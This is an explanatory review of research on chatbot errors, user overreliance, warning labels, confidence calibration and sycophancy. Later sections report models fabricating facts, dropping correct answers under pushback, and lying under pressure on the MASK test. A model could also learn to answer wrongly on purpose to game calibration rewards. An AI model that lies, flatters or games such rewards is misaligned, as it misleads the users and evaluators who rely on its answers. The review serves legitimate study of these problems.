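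They also hardly used the chatbot's own links. The chatbot cited sources for its answers, and the researchers made sure the links worked, but the cited pages made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. People who wanted to check searched for themselves. Because the 1% is a share of pages, we can't tell from it how many participants ever opened a cited link. But it suggests that few people follow OpenAI's advice to open the links when accuracy matters, even when they are willing to look things up.

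### Checking one AI with another

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who visited more AI sources, such as other chatbots or the summaries at the top of search results, were more accurate, but those who visited more ordinary web pages were not. This is surprising, because an independent source seems like a better check on a chatbot than a second AI.

People who consulted more AI sources were more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when it was right, but there was no statistically significant evidence that these sources helped them find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. A second AI thus mostly confirmed answers that were already correct. This can stop people from rejecting a right answer, but someone worried about errors needs help catching wrong ones.

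The choice of questions also put web search at a disadvantage. The researchers wanted questions that chatbots get wrong, and found that web pages often conflict on these or match only part of the question. They then took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a person who searched the web was likely to find a page that supported the false answer. Checking a museum's closing time on its official website, or a book's title in a library catalogue, should work much better.

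The results also do not show that consulting a second AI made people more accurate, because participants chose their own sources. Those who opened another chatbot may have been more persistent or better at asking questions. Two models may also agree because they make the same error.

Asking the same chatbot again is an even weaker check. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting of 77 people as they solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the model's answers and measured how many ended up in participants' work. Some of the people who relied on the model most hesitated over a false answer and asked the model about it, but then accepted it anyway.

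People who let more errors through also tended to skip the task's instructions, copy whole sections at once and return repeatedly to the model's answers. Those who let fewer through read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. A program could monitor users for these habits and interrupt only those who seem to need it. But the habits may be signs of haste or lack of interest, and stopping someone from copying a paragraph would not by itself make them notice the mistake in it. Liu and colleagues also told participants to use the model and set time limits that made its help necessary, which encouraged reliance.

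Arguing with a chatbot sometimes exposes an error. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, models that had to defend a false answer abandoned it in 8% of conversations, while models defending a true answer did so in only one of 1,467. Abandoning an answer was therefore a strong sign that it was false, but this happened too rarely to rely on. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, never did it in 702 conversations. Unlike ordinary chatbots, these models had instructions to hold their ground, and a chatbot that tends to agree with users may also abandon correct answers.

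### How far planted errors resemble ordinary ones

All but one of these experiments controlled when the AI was wrong, and they made it wrong far more often than a current chatbot is on most everyday questions. The share of followed answers that are false depends on this error rate. Suppose people follow 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are wrong, as in Shaw and Nave's experiment, about 46% of the answers people follow are false. If one answer in 20 is wrong, only about 4% are. The error rate might also change how often people accept answers. They may reject more in an experiment because they run into so many errors, and pay less attention to a chatbot that is nearly always right, as operators did with reliable machines.

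The researchers also chose the kind of error. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave the most tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, and Jones and colleagues' models argued for falsehoods. Many ordinary errors, such as a date that clashes with the rest of the answer, are easier to resist. Others are harder, because a made-up detail in an otherwise sound answer may give the reader no reason to doubt it, whereas a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it.

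The experiments differed in whether participants could check answers. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so, and Shaw and Nave gave their online participants a similar instruction. Their results show how people judge an answer with little to go on except their own reasoning, but not how many errors they would have caught if they had been free to search. Yazan and colleagues allowed searches, but their participants knew the extension was recording them and saw a search button under every question, so they probably checked more than they would at home.

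Low stakes push the results in the opposite direction. Participants lost little or nothing by being wrong, and Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that people reject more wrong answers when they are paid for accuracy and get immediate feedback. Real stakes can be far higher than 20 cents, but feedback usually comes late or never. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models made their own mistakes, as they do in ordinary use, but participants worked through invented cases instead of describing their own symptoms.

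The exact percentages therefore don't carry over to everyday use. The finding most likely to hold outside the laboratory is that people with no outside source and no feedback accept wrong answers nearly as often as right ones. It appeared with both puzzles and science questions, where people can at least reason about the answer. They are less able to reason about an unfamiliar fact.

### Judging without the chatbot

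People who use a chatbot to check facts may become worse at judging them on their own. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study by Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues, in which 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. Participants were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but in the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items was 15 percentage points lower than before the study began.

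If using the chatbot caused the decline, someone used to asking a chatbot whether stories are true would be less able to notice when it is wrong. The researchers classed a fifth of participants as having gradually moved from judging for themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance.

But 67 people and about 50 news items are a small basis for that conclusion. The 15-point decline comes from comparing participants with themselves a month earlier, so boredom or harder headlines could have contributed. How the chatbot helped also seems to matter. Guiding questions were associated with better unaided judgement later than direct answers were, although they slowed people down at first. About a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at spotting fake news, even as their performance declined.

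## Do general warnings change what users do?

The warning ChatGPT's users see most often is the line under the message box. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested nearly the same words on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three short patient descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

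Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it. This result is less conclusive than the paper's title, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. The data are consistent with the notice more than halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them.

The students were also wary to begin with. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it fully, they averaged 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with the students was already too low for a warning to reduce it much. A warning might have more effect on people who start out trusting a chatbot, but it would not fully protect them. Jones and colleagues warned all their participants, and a model still persuaded most of those who were unsure of their answer.

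Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so students weren't making a mistake whether they switched to ChatGPT's diagnosis or kept their own. The study can therefore test whether a notice makes people less willing to take advice in general, but not whether it helps them resist bad advice and accept good advice. The notice may have made students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

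### Disclaimers inside the answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used questions with right answers. Their 397 participants answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

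One group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw it with a reminder at the end to verify it because the model might lack the full context. A third group saw the advice with the model's least certain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw an argument for the answer without the answer itself. The table shows how often participants switched to the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

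| Version of the advice | Switched when the advice was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With the disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

Participants accepted less wrong advice with each of the three changes. Those who saw the highlighting or the implicit answer also accepted less right advice, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer measurably improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

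That result is weaker than it looks, because it was the only significant improvement among twelve comparisons of this ratio. Even if none of the changes had any effect, twelve independent comparisons would have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant difference. The improvement did not appear again in the jar task, where participants who saw the disclaimer moved less towards the advice but got no better at telling good estimates from bad. None of the three changes measurably improved people's final answers on either task.

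Experiments in which half of the advice is wrong also make anything that increases wariness look more useful than it would be with a more accurate chatbot. Suppose users get 100 pieces of advice that contradict their own answers. If 50 are wrong, the rates in the table imply that highlighting leads users to reject nine more wrong answers and seven more right ones. If only ten are wrong and the rates stay the same, users reject about two more wrong answers and 13 more right ones.

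In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tried a similar reminder in a real course at a Canadian university, where 199 computer science students took part for bonus marks. The students answered a hard database question alone, then revised their answers with help from a tutor built on GPT-4, which often explained the question badly. After consulting the tutor, students scored an average of 0.1 lower out of 1 and became more confident in their answers.

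Students whose tutor ended its replies with a caution lost 0.05 of a mark, while the others lost 0.14. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the paper's later statement that disclaimers improved performance is too strong. The warned students also wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words compared with 22 for the others, perhaps because they explained their problems more carefully.

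Since the tutor tended to mislead students on this question, any extra wariness would have helped them. The trial does not show whether they would also have doubted good advice. The disclaimer may have changed the advice itself, because the researchers produced it by instructing GPT-4 to end each response by mentioning its limitations, and such an instruction can affect the rest of a reply.

### A warning beside every answer

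The best evidence on general warnings comes from Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle fabrication and six a blatant one. One question was what colour the sun is when seen from space. The model's true answer was white, the subtle fabrication was pale violet, and the blatant one was neon green, supposedly a secret that space agencies guard closely. About half the participants saw a notice with every answer, warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

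| Average rating of accuracy, from 1 to 5 | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered participants' ratings of false answers but didn't change their ratings of true ones. A general warning is the same for every answer and doesn't identify which are false, so participants must have used their own knowledge to tell them apart. For example, a reader who half remembers that sunlight is white knows enough to reject the claim that the sun is violet, and a warning may prompt them to use that knowledge.

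If that is how it worked, a general warning should help people only when they know something about the subject or can reason about it. The other results fit this reasonably well. People could work through the logic questions but had little to help them judge an estimate of jellybeans, and Kıyak and colleagues had removed anything that would favour one diagnosis. This explanation is tentative because the experiments differed in many other ways and none of them varied what participants knew. If it is right, a general warning would not help someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar fact, since they have nothing to compare the answer with.

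The benefit was small. Warned participants failed to recognise 68% of the subtle fabrications and 43% of the blatant ones, compared with 75% and 52% for unwarned participants. They clicked "dislike" on false answers more often, but were just as likely to like or share them. Participants also had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which invites scrutiny that someone who just wants an answer may not give.

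### Seeing the same warning every day

All these experiments were short. Nahar and colleagues' participants typically finished in 16 minutes, and those who answered the logic questions typically took ten. But a regular user of ChatGPT may see its notice thousands of times, and people stop noticing repeated warnings, a process called habituation. Bo, Wan and Anderson acknowledge that their disclaimer might lose its effect in the same way, and expect such reminders to work best for new users or for tools that people use only occasionally.

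Users have good reason to stop noticing a warning that accompanies every chatbot answer. If one answer in 20 is wrong, the warning appears with 19 right answers for each wrong one. If the error rate falls to one in 200, it appears with 199. The operators Parasuraman and Riley described learned to ignore alarms that were usually false, and a permanent warning resembles those alarms because it appears whether or not the answer is wrong.

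The short experiments may therefore overstate the effect of a permanent notice. They also tested more conspicuous warnings than the ones most people see. Kıyak and colleagues displayed theirs prominently, Nahar and colleagues attached theirs to each answer, and Bo's teams made their two disclaimers part of the reply. None of these experiments compared a small line under the message box with no line.

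### Can a warning make a chatbot more credible?

Some people may even see a warning as a reason to trust. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short texts about finance, health and AI, some of which carried a disclaimer. Todkar reports that some took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty or self-awareness. One said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

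That reading is plausible, but the study provides little evidence that it is common. The reading rests on written comments, and the paper describes only one of them. To show that disclaimers raise trust, Todkar would have to compare trust in texts with and without them, and the paper does not report that comparison. It does report how much participants thought the disclaimer had influenced them, which averaged 3.40 out of 5 for texts with a disclaimer in bold type and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer. Because participants reported a moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, these ratings are not a good guide to what disclaimers do.

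The disclaimer described the AI texts as general information about AI systems, so participants may not have read it as a chatbot's caution about its own answer. Even if users do find such a caution honest, that is not evidence that the answer is true.

Research on human advisers has found other ways for disclosure to backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers with a conflict of interest. People who knew about the conflict still did not discount the biased advice enough. Disclosure could also make the advice worse, because advisers who had disclosed felt freer to exaggerate and had a strategic reason to. The same researchers examined both motives further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

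People who were told about an adviser's conflict of interest corrected for it too little, even though they could tell which way the advice was likely to lean. Chatbot users might also correct too little, since a notice that an answer may be wrong gives them no direction in which to correct. The other problem, that advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict, does not carry over directly, because a fixed notice does not make a chatbot start exaggerating.

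Some experiments find that disclosing conflicts of interest works, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A milder version of this objection applies to Nahar and colleagues' results. Their warning lowered ratings by 0.26 points for blatant fabrications but by only 0.16 for subtle ones, which are closer to the errors that deceive people in practice.

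### Less trust without surer decisions

A developer could replace the one-line notice with an explanation of the risks. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 American adults who were considering chatbots as a source of health information. One group saw only the usual small notice at the bottom of a simulated chat. The others first went through a series of cards, each of which described a risk and showed a conversation in which a chatbot responded badly. Some participants also read how features of language models, such as generating text by probability, lead to these risks.

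The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. But participants did not become more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 in the group that saw only the notice, a difference that could be due to chance. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Explaining how the risks arise did not help either.

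It is hard to say whether the drop in trust was an improvement. Among participants who saw only the notice, those who knew least about language models trusted them most, and the cards brought such people's trust closer to that of the better informed. Zhou and colleagues reasonably regard this as a correction, but the opinion of better-informed people doesn't measure how reliable a chatbot is. The participants were never tested on whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Confidence in one's decisions also doesn't show that they are good, and someone may feel less sure after reading about the risks because they have learned something.

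The cards did affect which tasks people would bring to a chatbot. They shifted people's preferences towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment. For companionship, people preferred the chatbot whether or not they had seen the cards. This difference makes sense if people were mainly worried about false statements, although a chatbot's advice can also harm a lonely person.

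People can also lose trust in AI without becoming any harder to mislead. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source before participants read AI-written misinformation. Participants became more sceptical of AI in general, but the misinformation influenced their reasoning about as much as before, so measuring only trust would have made the warning look successful.

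### Warnings about where a system fails

A warning can be more specific without judging each answer separately, by naming the kinds of question on which a system does badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings with 225 people, who had to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Each person judged 30 items, ten of them from two groups on which the AI was much less accurate than usual.

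Some participants worked alone. Others had the AI's help and knew that it was 90% accurate overall, which amounts to a general warning with a number. A third set had the same help and information, but whenever an item was one of the two types on which the AI was weak, they also saw the AI's accuracy on that type.

The extra information could significantly raise the accuracy of people working with the AI. They corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the items that carried a description, and they relied on the AI more for the rest. A general warning does not have this second effect. People who know where a system is weak can trust it elsewhere, so they can accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

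Participants' ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and helpfulness did not change significantly. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, had found that trust fell but people did not become more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Together, the two experiments give good reason to judge a warning by the decisions people make after reading it.

The benefit depended on whether people could already see that the AI was wrong and whether they could do better once they knew. For example, a person who learns that an AI confuses two species of bird still has to be able to tell them apart. A chatbot user can often look the answer up instead, which participants in such experiments usually cannot do.

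The researchers could also measure accuracy on each type of item and display the description at the right moment, because their AIs sorted items into fixed categories. Chatbot developers lack this advantage, since people can ask a chatbot anything and a question may belong to several categories. Developers would also have to update the descriptions with each new model, because error rates can change a great deal between versions. They could describe only a few weaknesses at a time. Cabrera and colleagues recommend short descriptions that suggest what to do and cover only common or serious failures, because people who see too many messages begin to ignore them.

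OpenAI's help page already lists kinds of content that are prone to error, but users have to find the page and remember it. The students with the GPT-4 tutor wanted something closer to what Cabrera and colleagues provided. When researchers asked the students what else they would have liked to know, they mentioned accuracy statistics, the course topics on which the tutor answered well, and a percentage showing its confidence in each answer.

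Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to introduce, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They consider targeted information more promising. Their view of general warnings may be slightly too harsh, since the review does not include Nahar and colleagues' experiment or the classroom trial, which both produced results relatively favourable to warnings. They also cite the experiment with logic questions and jars as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. But that experiment did not measure awareness separately, and the disclaimer was associated with a change in behaviour on the logic questions.

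The case for targeted warnings depends heavily on work by Cabrera and colleagues, who did not study chatbots. Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that compared a high-risk kind of content with a low-risk one. Researchers therefore do not yet know whether chatbot users who learn that citations are especially error-prone will check only the citations.

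## Can a chatbot say truthfully how sure it is?

The students in the classroom trial wanted their tutor to show a percentage for its confidence in each answer. A chatbot will usually give such a percentage when asked. But it generates the number the same way it generates a wrong answer, one word fragment at a time, so the number may be no more reliable than the answer it describes.

### Three ways to obtain a model's confidence

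The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to look at the probabilities from which it picks its next word fragment, or token. If a test offers four closing times for a museum, labelled A to D, and the model gives the token "B" a probability of 70%, its confidence in B is 70%. Free writing is harder to score because the model may divide its probability among "five", "5 pm" and "at five o'clock", so that no single wording looks likely even if their combined probability is high. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) describes a way around this that Kadavath and colleagues tried in 2022. They asked the model whether its own answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". In sufficiently large models, that probability was higher when the answer was right.

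Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten give a closing time of five o'clock, the confidence is 70%. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, so each date had a confidence of only a third. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is true, so a model that has learned an outdated closing time may repeat it ten times out of ten.

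The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to have the model state it, either as a number ("73% sure") or in hedging words such as "probably". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats numbers and hedges as separate signals.

Chatbot users can repeat a question by hand, but they normally see only the text, not the model's token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Good results for token probabilities therefore don't show that the percentage a chatbot states is reliable.

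### Scoring confidence against the facts

Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers and attaches one of two confidence levels to each.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

Researchers measure calibration by averaging the gaps, weighting each by the share of answers it covers. Here the average is 15 points, while a perfectly calibrated chatbot would score zero.

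Discrimination is measured by pairing every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, which count as one each. The two are tied in ten pairs, which count as half each, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in two, which count as zero. The score is therefore 17/24, or about 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

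A chatbot that attached "60%" to all ten answers would be perfectly calibrated, since six are right, but its discrimination would be 0.5. A user who knew the first chatbot's record could read its "90%" as 80% and its "60%" as 40%, which would bring the gap to zero and leave the discrimination at 0.71. Users can therefore correct poor calibration if the pattern holds, but they can't tell from the adjusted percentages which of the five most confident answers is wrong.

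The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The original labels score 0.225, labeling every answer "60%" scores 0.24, and the corrected labels score 0.20.

### Do the words match the internal signals?

A chatbot might use "perhaps" differently from most people and still be informative, if it always used the word for the same degree of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were consistent in this way on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by generating further answers and counting how many did not contradict it. They then averaged these figures for each hedging expression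 and used the averages to predict the confidence behind new sentences.

For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 11 percentage points on average for new questions from the same set and by 26 for questions from other sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 8 and 12 points. Every model did worse when the type of question changed.

Most models ranked the expressions in a fairly similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user can therefore learn something from whether a chatbot hedges, but little from whether it says "likely" or "probably". Larger models used the expressions more consistently but did not distinguish between them any better.

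These results concern agreement with the model's other answers, not with the facts. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* cites research in which hedging words were often better calibrated than other signals available from a single reply. Both findings can be true, because a hedging word can match a model's accuracy on one test and mean something else on another.

Stated percentages have a similar weakness. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and in African languages. In English, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probability. In the African languages, stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 56 points, and token probability by 43. The two signals differed little on a second test, but a user who had learned to trust the percentages in English would still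 have been badly misled on the first.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that asking a model for several guesses, with a probability for each, can improve its calibration, but that prompting alone doesn't consistently remove overconfidence.

### Why models guess instead of admitting doubt

The usual tests reward guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained invented facts.

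They propose telling the model, in each question, to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying this expected score by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so answering gains points on average only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. (The paper's text gives the penalty as two, but its formula gives three.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average and should abstain. With an 80% chance, it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

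The net score on AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. That may suit a quiz, but someone asking about a drug dose would want a much higher threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that no test can set penalties to match the harm an error would do to each user. They want the threshold stated so that one model can do well at any threshold, answering freely when the penalty for errors is small and holding back when it is large.

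Testers could then check how well a model gauges its uncertainty without asking for a percentage, by raising the threshold and seeing whether the model drops the answers most likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would pass. A user can add such a threshold to a question but shouldn't assume that the chatbot will follow it. DeepSeek-V3 made up three birthdays when told to answer only if it knew.

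### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers often train models by trial and error, rewarding right answers and giving nothing for wrong ones. This reward ignores confidence, and *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that rewarding only correctness can make calibration worse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reward that takes confidence into account. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. It scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then loses the squared difference between *q* and that score.

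A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence earns −1. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 100%, it earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If it states 60%, the average penalty falls from 0.4 to 0.24, so it earns 0.36, the most it can earn on average. In general, a model that states its true chance *p* earns *p*² on average, so it also gains by getting more answers right.

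If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the reward would favour exaggeration, because the same model would lose 0.48 on average by stating 60% and only 0.40 by stating 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) finds that two recently proposed rewards also don't guarantee that a model does best by stating the true probability.

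Rewarding calibration can favour wrong answers. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) warns that models may learn to do this if training rewards calibration alone. Damani and colleagues' reward gives this strategy zero, which is never better than an honest attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this result depends on the penalty having an upper limit. With an unlimited logarithmic penalty, a model that honestly stated a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average, so it would do better to answer wrongly on purpose and score zero.

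Training can make a chatbot's stated confidence considerably more accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for a training method called CalibSFT, with confidence averaged over several attempts that reached the same answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those used in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other kinds. Even after training, the gap on unfamiliar kinds of question was slightly larger than the gap on familiar kinds before training.

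Improving calibration may also mean fewer correct answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which allows for some loss. A model that abstains more will sometimes withhold a correct answer.

### What "Are you sure?" reveals

A user who doubts an answer will more naturally ask "Are you sure?" than ask for a percentage. Many models back down when questioned this way, even if their answer was right, a tendency called sycophancy. Saadat and Nemzer cite research that traces it partly to training, because human raters, and the automated scorers used in their place, sometimes prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a right one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models asked only "Are you sure?" changed 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

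Some of those changes may have been corrections. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) therefore separates *k*, the share of right answers that a model abandons when challenged, from *c*, the share of wrong answers that it corrects. If a fraction *a* of its first answers are right, a challenge changes its accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, so the challenge raises accuracy only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*).

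In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the two models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. By Lee's rule, challenging them would raise their accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of their first answers were right.

Lee challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and got better results by letting them write more. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers to questions from a general knowledge test, and its accuracy barely changed. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose from 66% to about 72%.

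Even in that favourable case, the model's reaction was weak evidence of whether a given answer was right. Of every 100 first answers, 66 were right, and the model kept 57 of them. Of the 34 wrong ones, it corrected about 15 and either kept the other 19 or exchanged them for different wrong answers. A user who saw the model keep its answer could therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it was right from 66% to about 75%, or somewhat higher if the model had exchanged some of the 19. The model also abandoned 11% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

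Challenging a chatbot's answer may help less on factual questions. *Not One Belief* (2026) looked at short factual answers and found that challenges with no new information made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones, probably because a model can redo a calculation but can't work out a date it never learned. The models were swayed when the user suggested a specific alternative, so a user who suspects an error should avoid suggesting the answer they expect.

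Newer and larger models also differ a great deal. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, comparing each reply to pushback with a reply to the same conversation without it. They gave six of the models arithmetic problems. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation in its reply, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer, depending on the wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 often showed no work. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it switched in 98% of the replies that showed no work, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

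A model's resistance to one kind of pressure did not predict its resistance to another. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. For Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points after an opposite opinion and 22 after mild doubt. Models changed their verdicts much more often on questions where their answers already varied, so a change is some evidence of uncertainty. But some models also changed their verdicts on questions they had answered identically 21 times in a row.

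If a chatbot changes its answer, the new reasoning is more useful than the change itself, because the user can check the reasoning. An apology followed by a different answer gives no more reason to believe the second answer than the first.

### Answers under pressure

Sycophancy or a task in which the truth is inconvenient can make a model abandon an answer it otherwise gives consistently. The MASK test compares a model's answers with and without six kinds of such pressure. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these include asking the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, to invent statistics and to defend an earlier lie.

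Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, ranging from 27% of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2). These rates don't cover every way to mislead, since evasive answers and omissions did not count as lies. When asked, models reported that they had lied, which suggests that the false statements were not simple mistakes.

More computing power had not made models more honest, and later results suggest that other design choices matter more. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3% for honesty, while the other models tested scored around 45%.

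Researchers can also raise these scores. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) altered the internal calculations of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, as it wrote, and raised its honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. But a higher score is not always an improvement. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) roughly halved the lying rate of two models, but one variant of the training lowered one model's rate partly by breaking it. Under pressure, that model often failed to finish its reasoning, and about a tenth of its replies answered a question that hadn't been asked.

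MASK tests only statements of fact, but the same pressure could also distort statements of confidence. If a business instructs its chatbot to reassure customers, the chatbot could say "I'm certain" when its answer is uncertain.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves among the ways to reduce harm from mistakes. An update on 18 August 2026 added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle questions based on false premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*).

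Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution that it uses in training Claude. The constitution's standards of honesty include being calibrated as well as truthful and transparent, according to *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* by the blogger thezvi. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, compares healthy dependence on an AI with dependence on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. People needn't verify everything such a source tells them, but their trust should respond to how reliable it is. This is close to what Lee and See called calibrated trust, and Askell and Carlsmith also hope that Claude will help bring it about.

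Both documents describe aims, and Anthropic says Claude's behaviour may fall short of them. On AA-Omniscience, leading models from both companies still gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on at least half of the questions they did not get right.

### Why trust an unreliable system about itself?

Relying on a chatbot's stated confidence can look circular, because a chatbot that is unreliable about dates may be just as unreliable about how well it knows them. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes this objection, describing stated confidence as simply more text. On this account, training teaches a model how confident people sound, but not how often they are right.

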